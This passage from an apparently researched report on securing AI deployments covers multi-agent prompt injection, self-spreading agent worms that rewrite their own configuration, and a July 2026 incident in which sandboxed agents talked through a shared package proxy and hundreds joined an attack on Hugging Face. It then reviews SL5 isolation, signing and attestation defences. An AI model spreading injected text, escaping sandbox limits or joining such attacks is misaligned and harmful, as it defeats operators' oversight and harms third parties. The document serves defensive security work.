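Dividing work between agents creates another way for outsiders' text to become instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent coordinated the work, another searched a database and a third sent messages. All three used CaMeL. A user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of some job applications, but the database contained an injected instruction to send the applicants' details to someone else as well.

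The first two agents carried out their plans correctly. The coordinating agent then put the summary, including the injected instruction, into its request to the third agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it added a step and sent the data to the outsider. The system as a whole broke CaMeL's rules even though each agent had followed them.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also proved that this weakness is general. If one agent can read untrusted text and agents can include what they read in requests to one another, some ordinary user request will put an outsider's text into another agent's instructions, however well each agent is protected separately. Multi-CaMeL prevents this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data. The instruction channel may not contain anything derived from a tool's results, and the receiving agent's planner can't see what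 is in the data channel.

#### Self-spreading prompts

Injected text can also instruct a model to copy that text into its output, where another model may read it and do the same. According to *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, an earlier demonstration called Morris II showed that such text could spread through applications built on language models. Another demonstration, Prompt Infection, spread it through messages between agents.

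*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) goes further, with an attack on agents that run for long periods and communicate with one another. A single message made the first agent change its own configuration. The agent then carried out the attacker's chosen action each time it restarted and passed the message to every new agent it met. The team tested the attack on five language models and reproduced it on a second agent framework.

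All of this happened on a controlled testbed, which can't show how often staff at a real organisation would notice something wrong. The attack depended on agents that could change their own configuration and accepted text from one another. An isolated document reader that only displays answers to a person has neither feature.

Whether such text spreads depends on how many agents read each copy and how many of them obey it. Suppose five other agents read each copy, and each agent has a 10 per cent chance of obeying it and passing it on. One affected agent affects 0.5 others on average, and the attack dies out after reaching about two agents in total. If the agents share a notice board that 50 others read, the average rises to five, and the attack keeps growing until it runs short of new agents. Reducing the chance to 1 per cent would bring the average back to 0.5. Operators can therefore stop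 the spread by limiting what agents share, even if they can't make every agent immune.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) distinguishes self-spreading prompts from worms that use a language model to plan break-ins. Self-spreading prompts need other AI systems to read and follow them. The worms attack ordinary computers through flaws and stolen passwords, and their targets need not run any AI.

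#### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in supposedly separate sandboxes communicated through a package proxy they all used. Text that some agents left on the proxy changed what others did. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

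OpenAI's technical report names messages between the models as one of three causes, along with impossible test tasks and the models' persistence over long periods. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, based its conclusions on the agents' messages and reasoning records. It did not check OpenAI's report, and because it relied on records OpenAI supplied, the two accounts are only partly independent.

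The incident shows that a service its operator installed only to supply software can also connect AI systems. No outsider planted the messages, so the incident was not a takeover as defined here. But an attacker who could write to a shared service like this might use it to reach every agent that reads from it.

The messages influenced other agents the same way an invoice could influence the customs model. An agent read a message, which became part of its context, and then acted differently. Neither report describes one agent changing another's weights. A fresh copy of the same model that had not read the messages would have started without their influence.

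OpenAI found that earlier training had made the model more likely to communicate in this way. In some training runs, agents had used improvised channels to help one another, and training had reinforced the behavior. This changed the model's weights, but OpenAI's own training software made the change before the July tests. The customs agency could create a similar problem if it trained its next model on saved documents and conversations, because text that had misled one model for a few minutes might then have a lasting effect on its successor.

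## What barriers between the system and the outside do these threats require?

The customs agency can disconnect every cable that leaves its building, but it has to let the invoices in because the system's job is to read them. Barriers can close some routes of attack but only narrow others. Which barriers are worth building depends on who is likely to attack and whether they want to steal something or interfere with the system.

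### RAND's security levels

Several recent designs for protected AI systems use a scale that the American research organisation RAND introduced in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each of its five levels describes the attackers that a system can withstand. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) summarises them:

| Level | Attacks the system can withstand |
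|---|---|
| SL1 | Attempts by amateurs |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| SL3 | Attacks by cybercrime syndicates or insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state-level institutions |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

The definitions of SL1 to SL4 require that a system can "likely" stop its attackers, but SL5 requires only that someone could plausibly claim it can. That seems reasonable, because nobody outside a leading intelligence service can test a system against that service's best methods.

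RAND concentrated on weights because anyone who obtains them can abuse the model almost without restraint. The customs agency's model is public, so it has no secret weights to protect, but RAND's list of attackers is still useful. A smuggling gang that can bribe a technician roughly matches the SL3 attacker, so the agency would take a serious risk by stopping at SL2 and would probably waste money by aiming for SL5.

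*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the scale to the research ideas behind a model. It leaves each organisation to weigh the value of the ideas it holds against the cost of protecting them, and warns that some measures might need government support and years of preparation.

### The SL5 Standard

In March 2026 a non-profit group called the SL5 Task Force published a first draft, version 0.1, of what the highest level would require. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. The attacker has years to work, a budget of up to $1 billion, and access that its state has built up over decades. The assumed main target is an AI company that has almost automated its own research.

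The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware. It adds them to an existing US government catalogue of security controls, and many other controls would still be necessary. The Task Force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Its aims include protecting integrity and availability as well as secrecy, so they cover both takeover and theft.

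The design has two layers. The outer one, the SL5 Network, has no connection to any outside network, though it may join several buildings. Inside it are Weight Enclaves, which contain every system that works directly with the protected weights, including those for training and inference. The control specifications set these rules:

- Each enclave has to fit within one facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly.
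- Only approved programs may run in an enclave. Staff must test and sign all code before it enters, and may not write and run code interactively inside.
- Every machine with network access to protected information has to be in a shielded room without wireless devices, cameras or microphones. People enter through two interlocking doors, and two authorised people must be present at all times.
- The racks that hold an enclave's systems must weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, which leaves one ten-billionth of the power.

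The last two rules would make radio-based covert channels such as AirHopper very difficult. Thiergart and colleagues also consider whether an advanced model might vary its own server's emissions to communicate.

The draft describes the enclaves as air-gapped, but it also lets systems in the outer network send requests to the models and deliver code. Strictly speaking, only the outer network is air-gapped, and the enclaves connect to it through tightly controlled links.

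The inner layer lets researchers keep working without putting every experiment next to the weights. AI models can write and run experiments in confined parts of the outer network, under looser rules. If one of these programs escaped its confinement, it would still have to get into an enclave to reach the weights. Systems inside a boundary also need to be separated from one another, because they may find ways to communicate, as in the July 2026 incident, when agents in separate sandboxes did so through a package proxy.

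### What an outbound limit protects

A hardware device at the edge of each enclave limits how many bits can leave per second. Even an intruder who controlled every computer inside could not send data out through that link any faster. The SL5 draft gives no figure for the limit but tells operators to choose one that makes theft of their model impractically slow.

A one-terabyte model is 8 trillion bits, so transferring it out at one gigabit (a billion bits) per second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. The same calculation gives the other times in the table.

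| What crosses the link | At 1 gigabit a second | At 1 megabit a second | At 10 kilobits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A one-terabyte model | 2.2 hours | 93 days | 25 years |
| The customs agency's 200-gigabyte model | 27 minutes | 19 days | 5 years |
| 1,000 pages of plain text (3 megabytes) | Under a second | 24 seconds | 40 minutes |
| A one-kilobyte command | Under a second | Under a second | Under a second |

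Outbound limits therefore protect large weights files well but documents poorly. They do little to prevent takeover, because an attacker's commands travel inwards and the replies can be short. Slowing inbound traffic to the same 10 kilobits a second would not help much either, because the 40 megabytes of altered weights that might carry a backdoor like BadEngram would still arrive in about nine hours.

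The times for weights are also somewhat optimistic, because an attacker could compress the model first, for example by storing each weight in four bits instead of 16. That would cut 25 years to about six, but reduce the quality of the stolen copy somewhat. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* describes a related defence, which verifies what the model sends out and is meant to lengthen covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years.

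A strict limit is practical only if users need far less data than the model contains. Ten kilobits a second is about 200 words a second, enough for about 50 people reading at an ordinary speed. That would suit the customs agency but not a public chatbot with millions of users. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and suggest that operators could send less by discarding the model's intermediate reasoning before sending an answer, combining results into summaries, or moving systems that need a lot of data into the enclave.

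### Encrypted links between sites

If the SL5 Network spans several buildings, traffic between them crosses ground that the operator doesn't control. The draft requires at least two encryption devices in a row at each connection, made by different companies, so an attacker who finds a flaw in one still has to get through another. Each device must meet Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US federal standard for encryption equipment.

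As with backup inference servers, the second device adds little if it shares the first one's code. The draft defines different suppliers as different manufacturers but does not address whether their products share code, so an operator who wants the full benefit of the second device would have to find out.

When traffic from an enclave leaves the shielded area, it must run through a hardened, alarmed conduit, even if it is encrypted. Data too large for the outbound limit must travel on encrypted physical media.

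One of the draft's three main open questions is whether all this would stop a leading state. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, notes that FIPS 140-3 was not written with nation-state attackers explicitly in scope. US government agencies and their contractors can get equipment certified to a higher standard, NSA Type 1, which Thiergart and colleagues say may be preferable where the government cooperates. They have not settled whether FIPS 140-3 Level 3 is enough without Type 1 certification.

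### Holding areas for imported data

The SL5 draft treats data from outside as a possible attack on the models, so all of it has to wait in a staging area physically separate from the internal systems. The process has three steps:

1. Automated screening examines the data for poisoned training examples, jailbreaks and other content meant to manipulate a model. It covers text, code, images, audio, video and configuration files, whatever their intended use.
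2. Data that passes may enter. Data that fails stays in quarantine.
3. People review what the screening has flagged, or at least a sample of it, before deciding whether to release it.

The draft's overview suggests that a person reviews every item, but the control specifications require human review only for quarantined data. A hidden instruction that the detector misses would therefore enter the system without human review. The adaptive attacks that Nasr and colleagues tested suggest that a prepared attacker could often get such an instruction past the detector.

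Thiergart and colleagues write that the best available detectors are insufficient against sophisticated attackers, and they list whether reliable detection is feasible as another main open question. They require operators to invest in research, keep samples of the attacks they catch, and record which version of the detector screened each item. When a better detector becomes available, the operator can scan old imports again. At the customs agency, a new scan could reveal a malicious letter months after the model read it, and officers could then recheck the consignments it affected.

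A holding area works better for software than for documents. While a software package waits, other organisations that received it may discover that it is malicious. Nobody else will receive the smuggler's invoice, so holding it would produce no such warning and would delay a container that is already at the port.

### RAND's inference data centre

An organisation that only runs a finished model can accept stricter barriers than one that trains models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes SL5 facilities built for this narrower job. The design relies on strict partitions, data diodes and formally verified protocols for messages between the parts.

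Partitions divide the system so that an attacker who takes over one part does not control the rest. A typical data diode sends data one way through an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a sensor at the other. The receiving end has no light source, so no software fault or wrong setting can reverse the flow. Ordinary network programs rely on the receiver to confirm that data has arrived. A diode blocks this confirmation, so operators need special software that can tolerate losses.

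The protection depends on which way the diode points. If the customs agency used one to bring in documents, malware inside could not send anything back through it, but the smuggler's instructions could still enter. A diode pointing out could deliver the inspection list to officers at the port without giving anyone a way to attack the model, but malware could use it to leak documents.

A data centre that answers questions from outside needs traffic in both directions. Two diodes, one each way, would again give an intruder a two-way channel unless something controlled the messages passing through them. The protocols are the rules for those messages. Formal verification proves mathematically that a design follows stated rules for every possible message, whereas testing covers only the messages somebody tried.

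A verified gateway could enforce rules that limit every incoming message to a short text question and every reply to a fixed length. This could block an attack like the one on Triton, which began with an oversized request and an error message that revealed too much, but a misleading sentence in an invoice would still get through because the rules allow sentences.

RAND accepts limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, which make the design unsuitable for general use. It recommends the centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It says operators could build them now with proven technologies. But its next step is detailed design and prototyping, so the cost and performance of a working centre are still unknown.

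Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, had described very similar choices in March. They began with the losses they wanted to prevent and removed every step and feature the centre could do without. The result was a custom system with fixed software, no networking, few physical deliveries and a minimal staff on site. Its users would have to tolerate delays and interruptions. Comer and Young concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has limited benefit, though they present this as a lesson from their design work, not a measured result.

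If the software never changed, the customs agency would no longer receive the monthly delivery that could bring in a package like the malicious LiteLLM. But every undiscovered flaw would also remain, which is easier to accept in a small, specially written program than in a document reader assembled from hundreds of open-source packages.

### NIST's gap analysis

Most AI systems run in more ordinary data centres. In July 2026, the US standards agency NIST published a draft, SP 800-239, that compares these data centres with the supercomputers already covered by its security guidance. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) divide a data centre into four zones (computing, storage, access and management) and look for threats that the older guidance does not cover.

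They find that the exposure of supercomputers and AI data centres differs most in the access zone, which connects the data centre to outside networks. On a supercomputer, this zone mainly handles logins and file transfers. In an AI data centre, it also has a gateway that accepts a stream of requests, and the data centre may fetch documents from outside while the model is answering. Questions to a model are longer and more general than requests to ordinary software, so traditional checks on what each user may do are often inadequate.

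The management zone also matters, because it reaches the management controller on every server. Guo and Tomlinson rank threats to firmware among the most significant facing AI data centres. They also count AI agents as potential insiders.

Their recommendations are more general than the SL5 draft's. They advise operators to log requests and answers, screen prompts, check every request, including internal ones, and require human approval before a new model goes into use. The draft mentions limits on boundary traffic only as an option for some high-security centres, and air gaps only as something that data-protection rules sometimes require. An operator could use it to find missing defences but not to decide how strong each one should be.

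Guo and Tomlinson leave buildings, power and cooling, and personnel to separate work. They conclude that there are no established security standards specifically for AI data centres. NIST took comments on the guidance until 25 September and does not appear to have published a revised version by early October. The guidance is voluntary for private companies, although the law firm Wiley, in an alert republished by Mondaq as *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, expects that government contracts may eventually require it. It does not apply to national security systems without approval from the officials responsible for them, so many of the isolated systems now in use probably fall outside it.

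NIST may also be looking at the levels between ordinary practice and SL5. NIST's (2026) agenda for a workshop on data-centre security lists a talk on the SL5 draft and another on a RAND standard for SL3. The SL3 standard would be closer to what the customs agency needs.

### Which barrier stops which attack

The table matches the attacks in earlier sections to the barriers that address them most directly. Some barriers are settings or working rules, because some attacks have no physical barrier.

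| Route of attack | Main barrier | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| A request interface or tool connection left open | No outside connection, or a firewall that blocks traffic in both directions | An attack from another machine inside the boundary |
| Management controllers | A separate management network inside the air gap | An attack from an administrator's infected computer |
| The package proxy | An approved list, with deliveries through a holding area | A malicious version of an approved package |
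| Infected drives | Drives that enter but never leave, or an inward data diode | Planted code that needs no reply |
| Software updates and model files | A holding area, a waiting period and a rule that only approved programs run | Code that stays inactive while anyone is testing it |
| Flaws in copied code | No outside connection, and separate code in backup devices | A document that exploits the program reading it |
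| A backdoor in the weights | None that recognises it, though outbound limits restrict what it can steal | A trigger in an ordinary document |
| Changes to weights in memory | No unapproved programs on the servers that hold the weights | Hidden code in an approved program |
| Prompt injection | Limits on tools, with screening for crude attempts | A false but plausible statement |
| Covert channels | Shielding, and no phones or other receivers nearby | Data that leaves by an ordinary route |
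| Theft of weights over a network | A hardware limit on outbound traffic | An insider who carries out a drive |

Barriers are least effective against the backdoor and prompt injection. The attacker can put the trigger or instruction in material that the system exists to process, so a tighter boundary would also stop legitimate work. The customs agency would gain more from opening containers at random, or from checking declared weights on its own scales, than from another layer of shielding.

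### The case for full air gaps

An air gap protects against network attacks that nobody has discovered yet, while patches and screening protect only against threats somebody has already recognised. With an air gap, the agency's administrators would not have needed to know about the Triton flaws to be safe from someone exploiting them over the internet.

An air gap also forces attackers to plan without feedback. That extra work would deter many criminals, but Stuxnet shows that a determined state may attack anyway.

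Supporters of stronger isolation can also point to the weakness of the alternatives. According to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, one report found that neither existing data centres nor AI companies could stop state-level attackers from stealing model weights. This finding supports stronger isolation for valuable secret models, but it is less relevant to a public model whose operator is worried about false answers.

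### The case against

#### Slower research

Researchers often learn by changing a few lines of code, running the program and looking at the result. In a Weight Enclave, they would first have to submit each change for testing and signing. The SL5 draft tries to reduce the delay by allowing quick experiments in the outer network, but work that needs direct access to the weights, such as studying a model's internal activity, would still be slow. A company that accepted these rules could fall behind competitors that did not, which may be why the Task Force wants to prepare the option of SL5 rather than impose it at once.

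The customs agency would lose much less, because nobody there is developing a new model.

#### Delayed patches

Every update has to pass through the holding area and then wait for the next delivery, while attackers are getting faster. Guo and Tomlinson report that the average time between a flaw's disclosure and its first confirmed use in an attack has fallen sharply since 2018, and that AI helps attackers develop new methods quickly.

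Delivering fixes faster to the programs that open outsiders' files would reduce the danger, but each additional delivery could also bring in malware.

#### Training across several sites

Developers sometimes train one model across several data centres because a single site can't supply enough power or cooling. Guo and Tomlinson cite Microsoft, which connects distant sites with dedicated fibre so that they can train together in near real time.

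The SL5 rules would make training across sites very difficult, though this doesn't affect organisations that don't train models. If each site had to send a terabyte of updates through a limit of one megabit per second, a single exchange would take 93 days. Couriers carrying encrypted drives could be faster, and Thiergart and colleagues speculate that daily exchanges by courier might work for one kind of training. They acknowledge that training across sites may be infeasible under their rules and ask for other ideas.

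#### Dependence on staff

Without a network connection, people have to carry in every update and repair every fault on site. Stuxnet's makers and GoldenJackal both relied on such people, and an air gap makes each person with this access more important.

The SL5 draft sorts staff into five grades by how close their work brings them to the protected models. Those with unescorted access to the shielded rooms go through interviews and intensive monitoring, and the employer screens them again every 13 months. Two people must approve important operations on the weights. If the room is staffed around the clock, a two-person rule requires 336 working hours a week, or more than eight full-time employees, not counting holiday cover.

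Private employers can't search government intelligence files, so their checks may miss a foreign agent. The draft's third main open question is whether they can vet staff well enough without government help. Customs officers already work for a government, so their agency may be able to use official vetting. An outside technician who replaces a server board may not have been vetted this way, and would need an escort who understands the work.

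### What the SL5 draft leaves undecided

Thiergart and colleagues also list many smaller questions, several of them about the barriers. They have not set bandwidth limits for models of different sizes. They don't know whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, or whether separate secure areas can safely share power, cooling and fire suppression. The encryption devices are meant to cut the link when they fail, so operators need an equally secure spare path, which the draft does not yet describe.

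Other questions are legal. Screening that works for American employees may have no equivalent for foreign staff or overseas offices. California and Illinois restrict how employers monitor people, which could rule out some of the supervision expected in the draft.

The draft also calls for its protected buildings to follow US government rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets, but it lets a company's own chief security officer or site security manager certify compliance. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether such a certificate provides meaningful assurance. A security chief whose employer has just paid for an expensive building would be under pressure to approve it, and an outside customer would have little way of knowing what the inspection missed.

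## How can operators check that the code, weights and hardware are unaltered?

Operators can check much of a system themselves instead of relying on someone else's certificate. The checks cover the software from the drive it arrives on to the memory of the chips that run it. Each check depends on something the operator already trusts, such as a publisher's key or a chip, and an attacker who controls that trusted item can pass the check.

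### Hashes and signatures

When a drive arrives, the customs agency should check its files using a cryptographic hash, a kind of checksum that resists deliberate tampering. The widely used SHA-256 reduces a file of any size to 256 bits. The only known way to make a second file with the same hash is trial and error, which would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, a number with 78 digits. Hashing the agency's 200-gigabyte model at a gigabyte a second takes a little over three minutes.

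A matching hash proves that a file is identical to the one hashed earlier but, as Nesbitt points out in *Signing is for the bad days* (2026), not that the earlier file was the right one. If the agency had downloaded the malicious LiteLLM package and recorded its hash, every later check would have succeeded.

A digital signature ties the hash to a publisher. The publisher keeps a private key secret and gives everyone a public key. It uses the private key and the file's hash to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature matches the file. This suits an isolated system because the agency needs a trustworthy copy of the public key only once, but would need a trustworthy hash for every new file. The agency can also check the signature inside the locked room, after the file has passed through any office computer that might have altered it.

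A signature gives more assurance when the signer also controls how the file is made. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) contrasts Linux distributions such as Debian with programming-language registries. Debian builds programs on its own machines, from source code that vetted people upload, and signs the result. The language registries accept packages from anyone with an account. A language registry's signature proves that a package matches what somebody uploaded, which exposes tampering on a copy of the registry. But an attacker who uploads a package with a stolen token, as the LiteLLM attackers seem to have done, gets the same signature as the real developer.

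An attacker with a publisher's signing key can sign malware in the publisher's name, as Stuxnet's makers did. A signature also can't rule out a backdoor that the publisher unknowingly trained into the model.

The signing service Sigstore reduces the danger of stolen keys by using short-lived keys. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) explains that Sigstore ties each temporary key to an identity the developer already established elsewhere, and that a public log lets others verify the signature. Publishers can search the log for signatures they did not make. An air-gapped system can't consult the log, so the agency has to bring in evidence of the log entry with the file.

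### The state of model signing

Model signing is newer than package signing and much less common. The main standard is the Model Signing specification from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). A model that follows it comes with a signed list of hashes covering every file in the model's folder. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has used the specification since March 2025 to sign all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue. OpenSSF has also worked with Google's model-sharing site Kaggle on a prototype that signs models automatically when developers upload them.

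Signatures have no effect unless somebody checks them. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that operators still have to set up this check manually when a server downloads a model. However, the enterprise Linux company Red Hat ships a tool that can check a model before the inference server starts.

Nobody appears to have published a figure for the share of models that carry a signature. The available figures cover how many developers describe where their model came from. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the records of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face. Only 29.6 per cent named a base model, and 7.1 per cent listed their training datasets. Some of the others may have been trained from scratch and so had no base model to name. Even a complete description is weaker evidence than a signature, because anyone who uploads a model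 can falsify its description.

Two common practices can leave an operator running files that no signature covers.

Many people run quantised models, which store each weight in fewer bits to save memory. At four bits per weight instead of 16, the agency's model would shrink from 200 gigabytes to 50. But quantising changes the file, so the original developer's signature would no longer match it. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) takes its title from this difference between the signed file and the one in use. If the agency downloads a copy that a stranger quantised, it has to trust the stranger. It could instead download the signed original, quantise it on a machine it trusts, and sign the result with its own key.

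Developers may also sign the weights but not the accompanying templates and configuration files, which people often change after signing. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that this makes possible. Signing the whole release, and verifying it when the model runs, would prevent the attack, but the paper finds that people rarely do this on open model sites, where they treat templates as files to edit freely.

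If a model has no signature, an operator can still compare it with the model it supposedly came from. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) describes a tool that compares two models' designs and, if that is inconclusive, compares patterns in their weights that survive fine-tuning. The tool could expose a false claim that a developer trained a model from scratch. It can't rule out tampering, because a backdoored copy of a genuine model is still related to the original.

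#### Provenance before behaviour

*Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) introduced joint guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA, which puts confirming a model's origin before testing it. One reason for this order is that test results apply only to the exact file tested. If an operator tests one copy and installs another without comparing them, the results may not apply to the model in use.

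Operators need to do more than check provenance. Help Net Security reports that the guidance also tells organisations to watch for changes to the sites that distribute a model, and to keep defences they can update faster than the weights, such as input filters and human oversight. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that NVIDIA followed on 1 December with tools for testing models and reducing the risks found. These tools could help the agency with the second step, but they would not identify who had altered a model.

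### Records of how software was built

A build record is a signed statement of how a file was built. The usual format, SLSA, lists the build service, the instructions and settings it used, and the hashes of the other packages it included. The agency can use this record to confirm that a package was built from a project's public source code on an approved service, not on an unknown person's laptop.

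A build record can be accurate even when the package is malicious. In December 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics, a popular image-recognition package. Nesbitt explains that their earliest malicious releases came out of the project's own release process, so they carried valid records. The attackers uploaded a later batch with a stolen token, and those packages had no records, which helped investigators tell the two batches apart. A rule that every package must have a valid build record would have blocked only the later batch.

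PyPI's default record identifies the account or automated process that uploaded the file but does not include the full build details. Developers can also add records after publication, so the agency's package proxy would have to check again for records that were missing when it fetched a package.

For some software, an operator can go further by rebuilding the program from its source code and comparing the hashes. This is rarely possible with a model, because the operator would need the original training data, which most developers don't publish, and enough computing power to repeat the training. For now, the agency has to largely trust the developer's account of the training.

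### Verified start-up

Hashes and signatures on files are little use if an attacker already controls the computer that checks them. Verified start-up addresses this by starting from a small program and a public key that the manufacturer built into the hardware. That program checks the next program's signature before running it, and each program does the same for the one after it until the operating system starts. Secure Boot is the common version on servers.

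Many machines also record what they start. A security chip holds a value that software can't simply overwrite. Before each program runs, the chip updates the value:

new value = H(old value ‖ H(program))

H is the hash function, and ‖ means the chip joins the two values before hashing them. Changing any program, or the order in which programs run, produces a different final value. Malicious software that runs later can't restore the expected value without restarting the machine.

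The check fails if someone can turn it off, as NVIDIA's researchers did through a management controller. It can also accept an old program with a known flaw, because the signature on that program is still valid. BlackLotus, malware that ESET analysed in 2023, got past Secure Boot by using its own copy of an outdated Windows start-up program. Microsoft had fixed the flaw more than a year earlier but had not yet put the old copies on the list of banned programs. An isolated system receives that list only when someone carries it in, so the agency should treat each new version as an urgent update.

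Verified start-up also does not protect against attacks after the machine has started. An intruder who used the Triton flaws would have entered through approved software on a correctly started server. The management controller and network cards have their own firmware, which the server's start-up check may not cover.

### Attestation

The start-up record is useful only if another machine can read it reliably. An attacker who controls a server could make it display any values they liked. Attestation prevents this with a signature from a key that the server's own software can't read:

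1. A separate checking machine sends the server a random number.
2. The security chip signs the random number together with the start-up values.
3. The checking machine verifies the signature, using the manufacturer's certificate for that chip.
4. It compares the values with a list that the operator prepared from a trusted installation. If they differ, it can keep the server off the network or withhold the key to the encrypted weights.

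The random number stops an attacker from reusing an old reply. An attacker might still forward the request to an uncompromised server and return that server's reply. To prevent this, the agency should record each chip's identity on delivery and accept a reply only from the chip that belongs in that server.

On an air-gapped system, the checking machine has to be inside the isolated network. It should run as little software as possible, since an intruder who controlled it could approve anything. Every software update changes the expected values, so someone also has to prepare a new list of them for each monthly delivery.

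A successful attestation proves that a particular chip recorded the expected programs at start-up. A flawed or malicious program passes if the operator approved it. The malicious LiteLLM package would have passed if the agency had installed it on the trusted machine that supplied the expected values.

### Checking weights in memory

To detect changes made to the weights after start-up, the operator has to hash the copy in the accelerators' memory. The inference server may convert or rearrange the weights as it loads them, so the bytes in memory may not match the file on disk. The agency could load a verified copy on a trusted machine with the same software and accelerators, divide the loaded weights into blocks, and record each block's hash for later comparison.

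Checking everything continuously would slow the model, but the agency could check random samples. Suppose it divides the 200 gigabytes into 200,000 blocks of one megabyte and checks a random 1 per cent of them every minute. A backdoor that altered 40 megabytes of weights would affect at least 40 blocks. The chance of checking at least one of them is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33 per cent, in the first minute and about 98 per cent within ten minutes. The chance of catching a single flipped bit would be only 1 per cent a minute, so finding it would take 100 minutes on average.

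An attacker who can write to the memory could restore the original weights before a check, but checking randomly chosen blocks makes this hard to time. The hashing also has to cover the program code on the card and run somewhere that an intruder with full control of the host can't reach.

### Protected execution on processors and GPUs

Recent server processors from Intel and AMD can run a program in a protected area that the rest of the machine, including its operating system, can't read. The processor encrypts the area's memory with a key that never leaves the chip. Attestation can cover the program in the protected area, so the program's owner can check it before sending it anything secret. NVIDIA has extended the idea to its data-centre GPUs. The protected area encrypts the data it sends to the GPU, and the GPU blocks the host from reading the GPU's memory.

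One use is to tie secret weights to particular machines. The company OPAQUE has published an open standard for this, the Weight Custody Manifest, which lets only approved hardware decrypt the weights. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reports that OPAQUE's public demonstration used synthetic evidence rather than evidence from real chips, so it does not show how well the standard would work in practice.

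The customs agency needs secrecy less because its model is public, but it could use protected execution to keep an intruder on the host from changing the model. The smuggler's invoice would still work because the protected program has to read invoices.

#### The SL5 requirements for accelerators

The SL5 draft would require each accelerator to protect itself without relying on the host. The table lists several requirements that Thiergart and colleagues set out for chips in a Weight Enclave, along with the attacks each should prevent.

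| Requirement | What it should prevent |
|---|---|
| An identity key built into the chip and key storage that the host can't read | Another device posing as the accelerator |
| Memory isolation that the accelerator controls | An intruder on the host reading or changing the weights |
| Encrypted links between accelerators | Someone reading or altering data as it passes between chips |
| Firmware that the manufacturer has signed | Altered firmware that turns off the other protections |
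| Signatures on all other code that runs on the chip | An attacker's own program, such as one that uses Rowhammer |
| Tamper protection for the processing cores and memory | Physical attacks where data is unencrypted |

Accelerators would also have to authenticate each other before exchanging data. Operators would repeat attestation continuously and keep logs that reveal tampering. Before accepting a delivery, they would test a sample of the chips, for example by checking that the chips reject unsigned firmware. Such a test probably wouldn't find circuits like HAMLOCK's, so under the draft, manufacturers would also guard against tampering during design and production.

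Thiergart and colleagues identify security gaps in current chips. On NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, memory isolation and code verification depend on the protected area of the server's main processor, so an attacker who breaks that protection may also defeat the GPU's. Commercial manufacturers also leave physical attacks out of their threat models, which list the attacks their products should withstand.

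The remaining gap is that an intruder on the host might leak data by running several approved operations in an unintended order. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack. A 2024 research design called Ascend-CC has the accelerator's firmware check that operations run in an approved order. An operator could also combine many small operations into a few large ones and verify that those can't leak data. This wouldn't need the manufacturer's help, but it could make the software harder to write. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether either method would be practical for ordinary training and inference.

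They are also unsure whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. Manufacturers have to design these features into the chip, so an operator can't add them after buying it.

#### TEE.fail

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, a physical attack on protected execution. They placed a device between a server's DDR5 memory and its motherboard and recorded the encrypted data that passed through. The server's processor produces the same encrypted data each time it writes the same data to the same address. The researchers could use these repetitions to work out secrets, including keys that sign attestations. Their equipment cost less than $1,000.

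An attacker with a stolen attestation key can make an unprotected machine appear protected. The signature is valid, so the machine checking it can't detect that the key has left the chip. The researchers also used the attack to undermine NVIDIA's GPU protection, which shows the danger of relying on the main processor.

The attacker needs to open the server, install the device and control the operating system. Intel and AMD replied that such physical attacks are outside their threat models. That position is reasonable for a guarded data centre, where few people can touch the machines, but less reassuring when a company sends secret weights to a customer's building, where the customer can open the server in private.

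For the customs agency, TEE.fail is mainly a reason to supervise repairs. A technician replacing a memory module has the physical access the attack requires and might have an accomplice already on the network. The technician's escort should compare the server with photographs taken on delivery. The agency could also seal the cases so it would notice if anyone had opened one between visits.

### Returning to a trusted state

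If a check fails, the agency should disconnect the server from the rest of the isolated network, leave it switched on, and copy its memory and logs to new drives. Just restarting the server would erase evidence, and wouldn't help if the attacker had also changed the disk or the firmware. Meanwhile, officers can go back to reading the paperwork themselves.

The agency then has to rebuild the system from copies that the attacker couldn't have changed. A backup on a connected disk isn't enough, because an intruder could have altered it along with the original. The agency should keep these copies offline, preferably on media that can't be rewritten:

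- the model's weights, templates and configuration files, with their signatures
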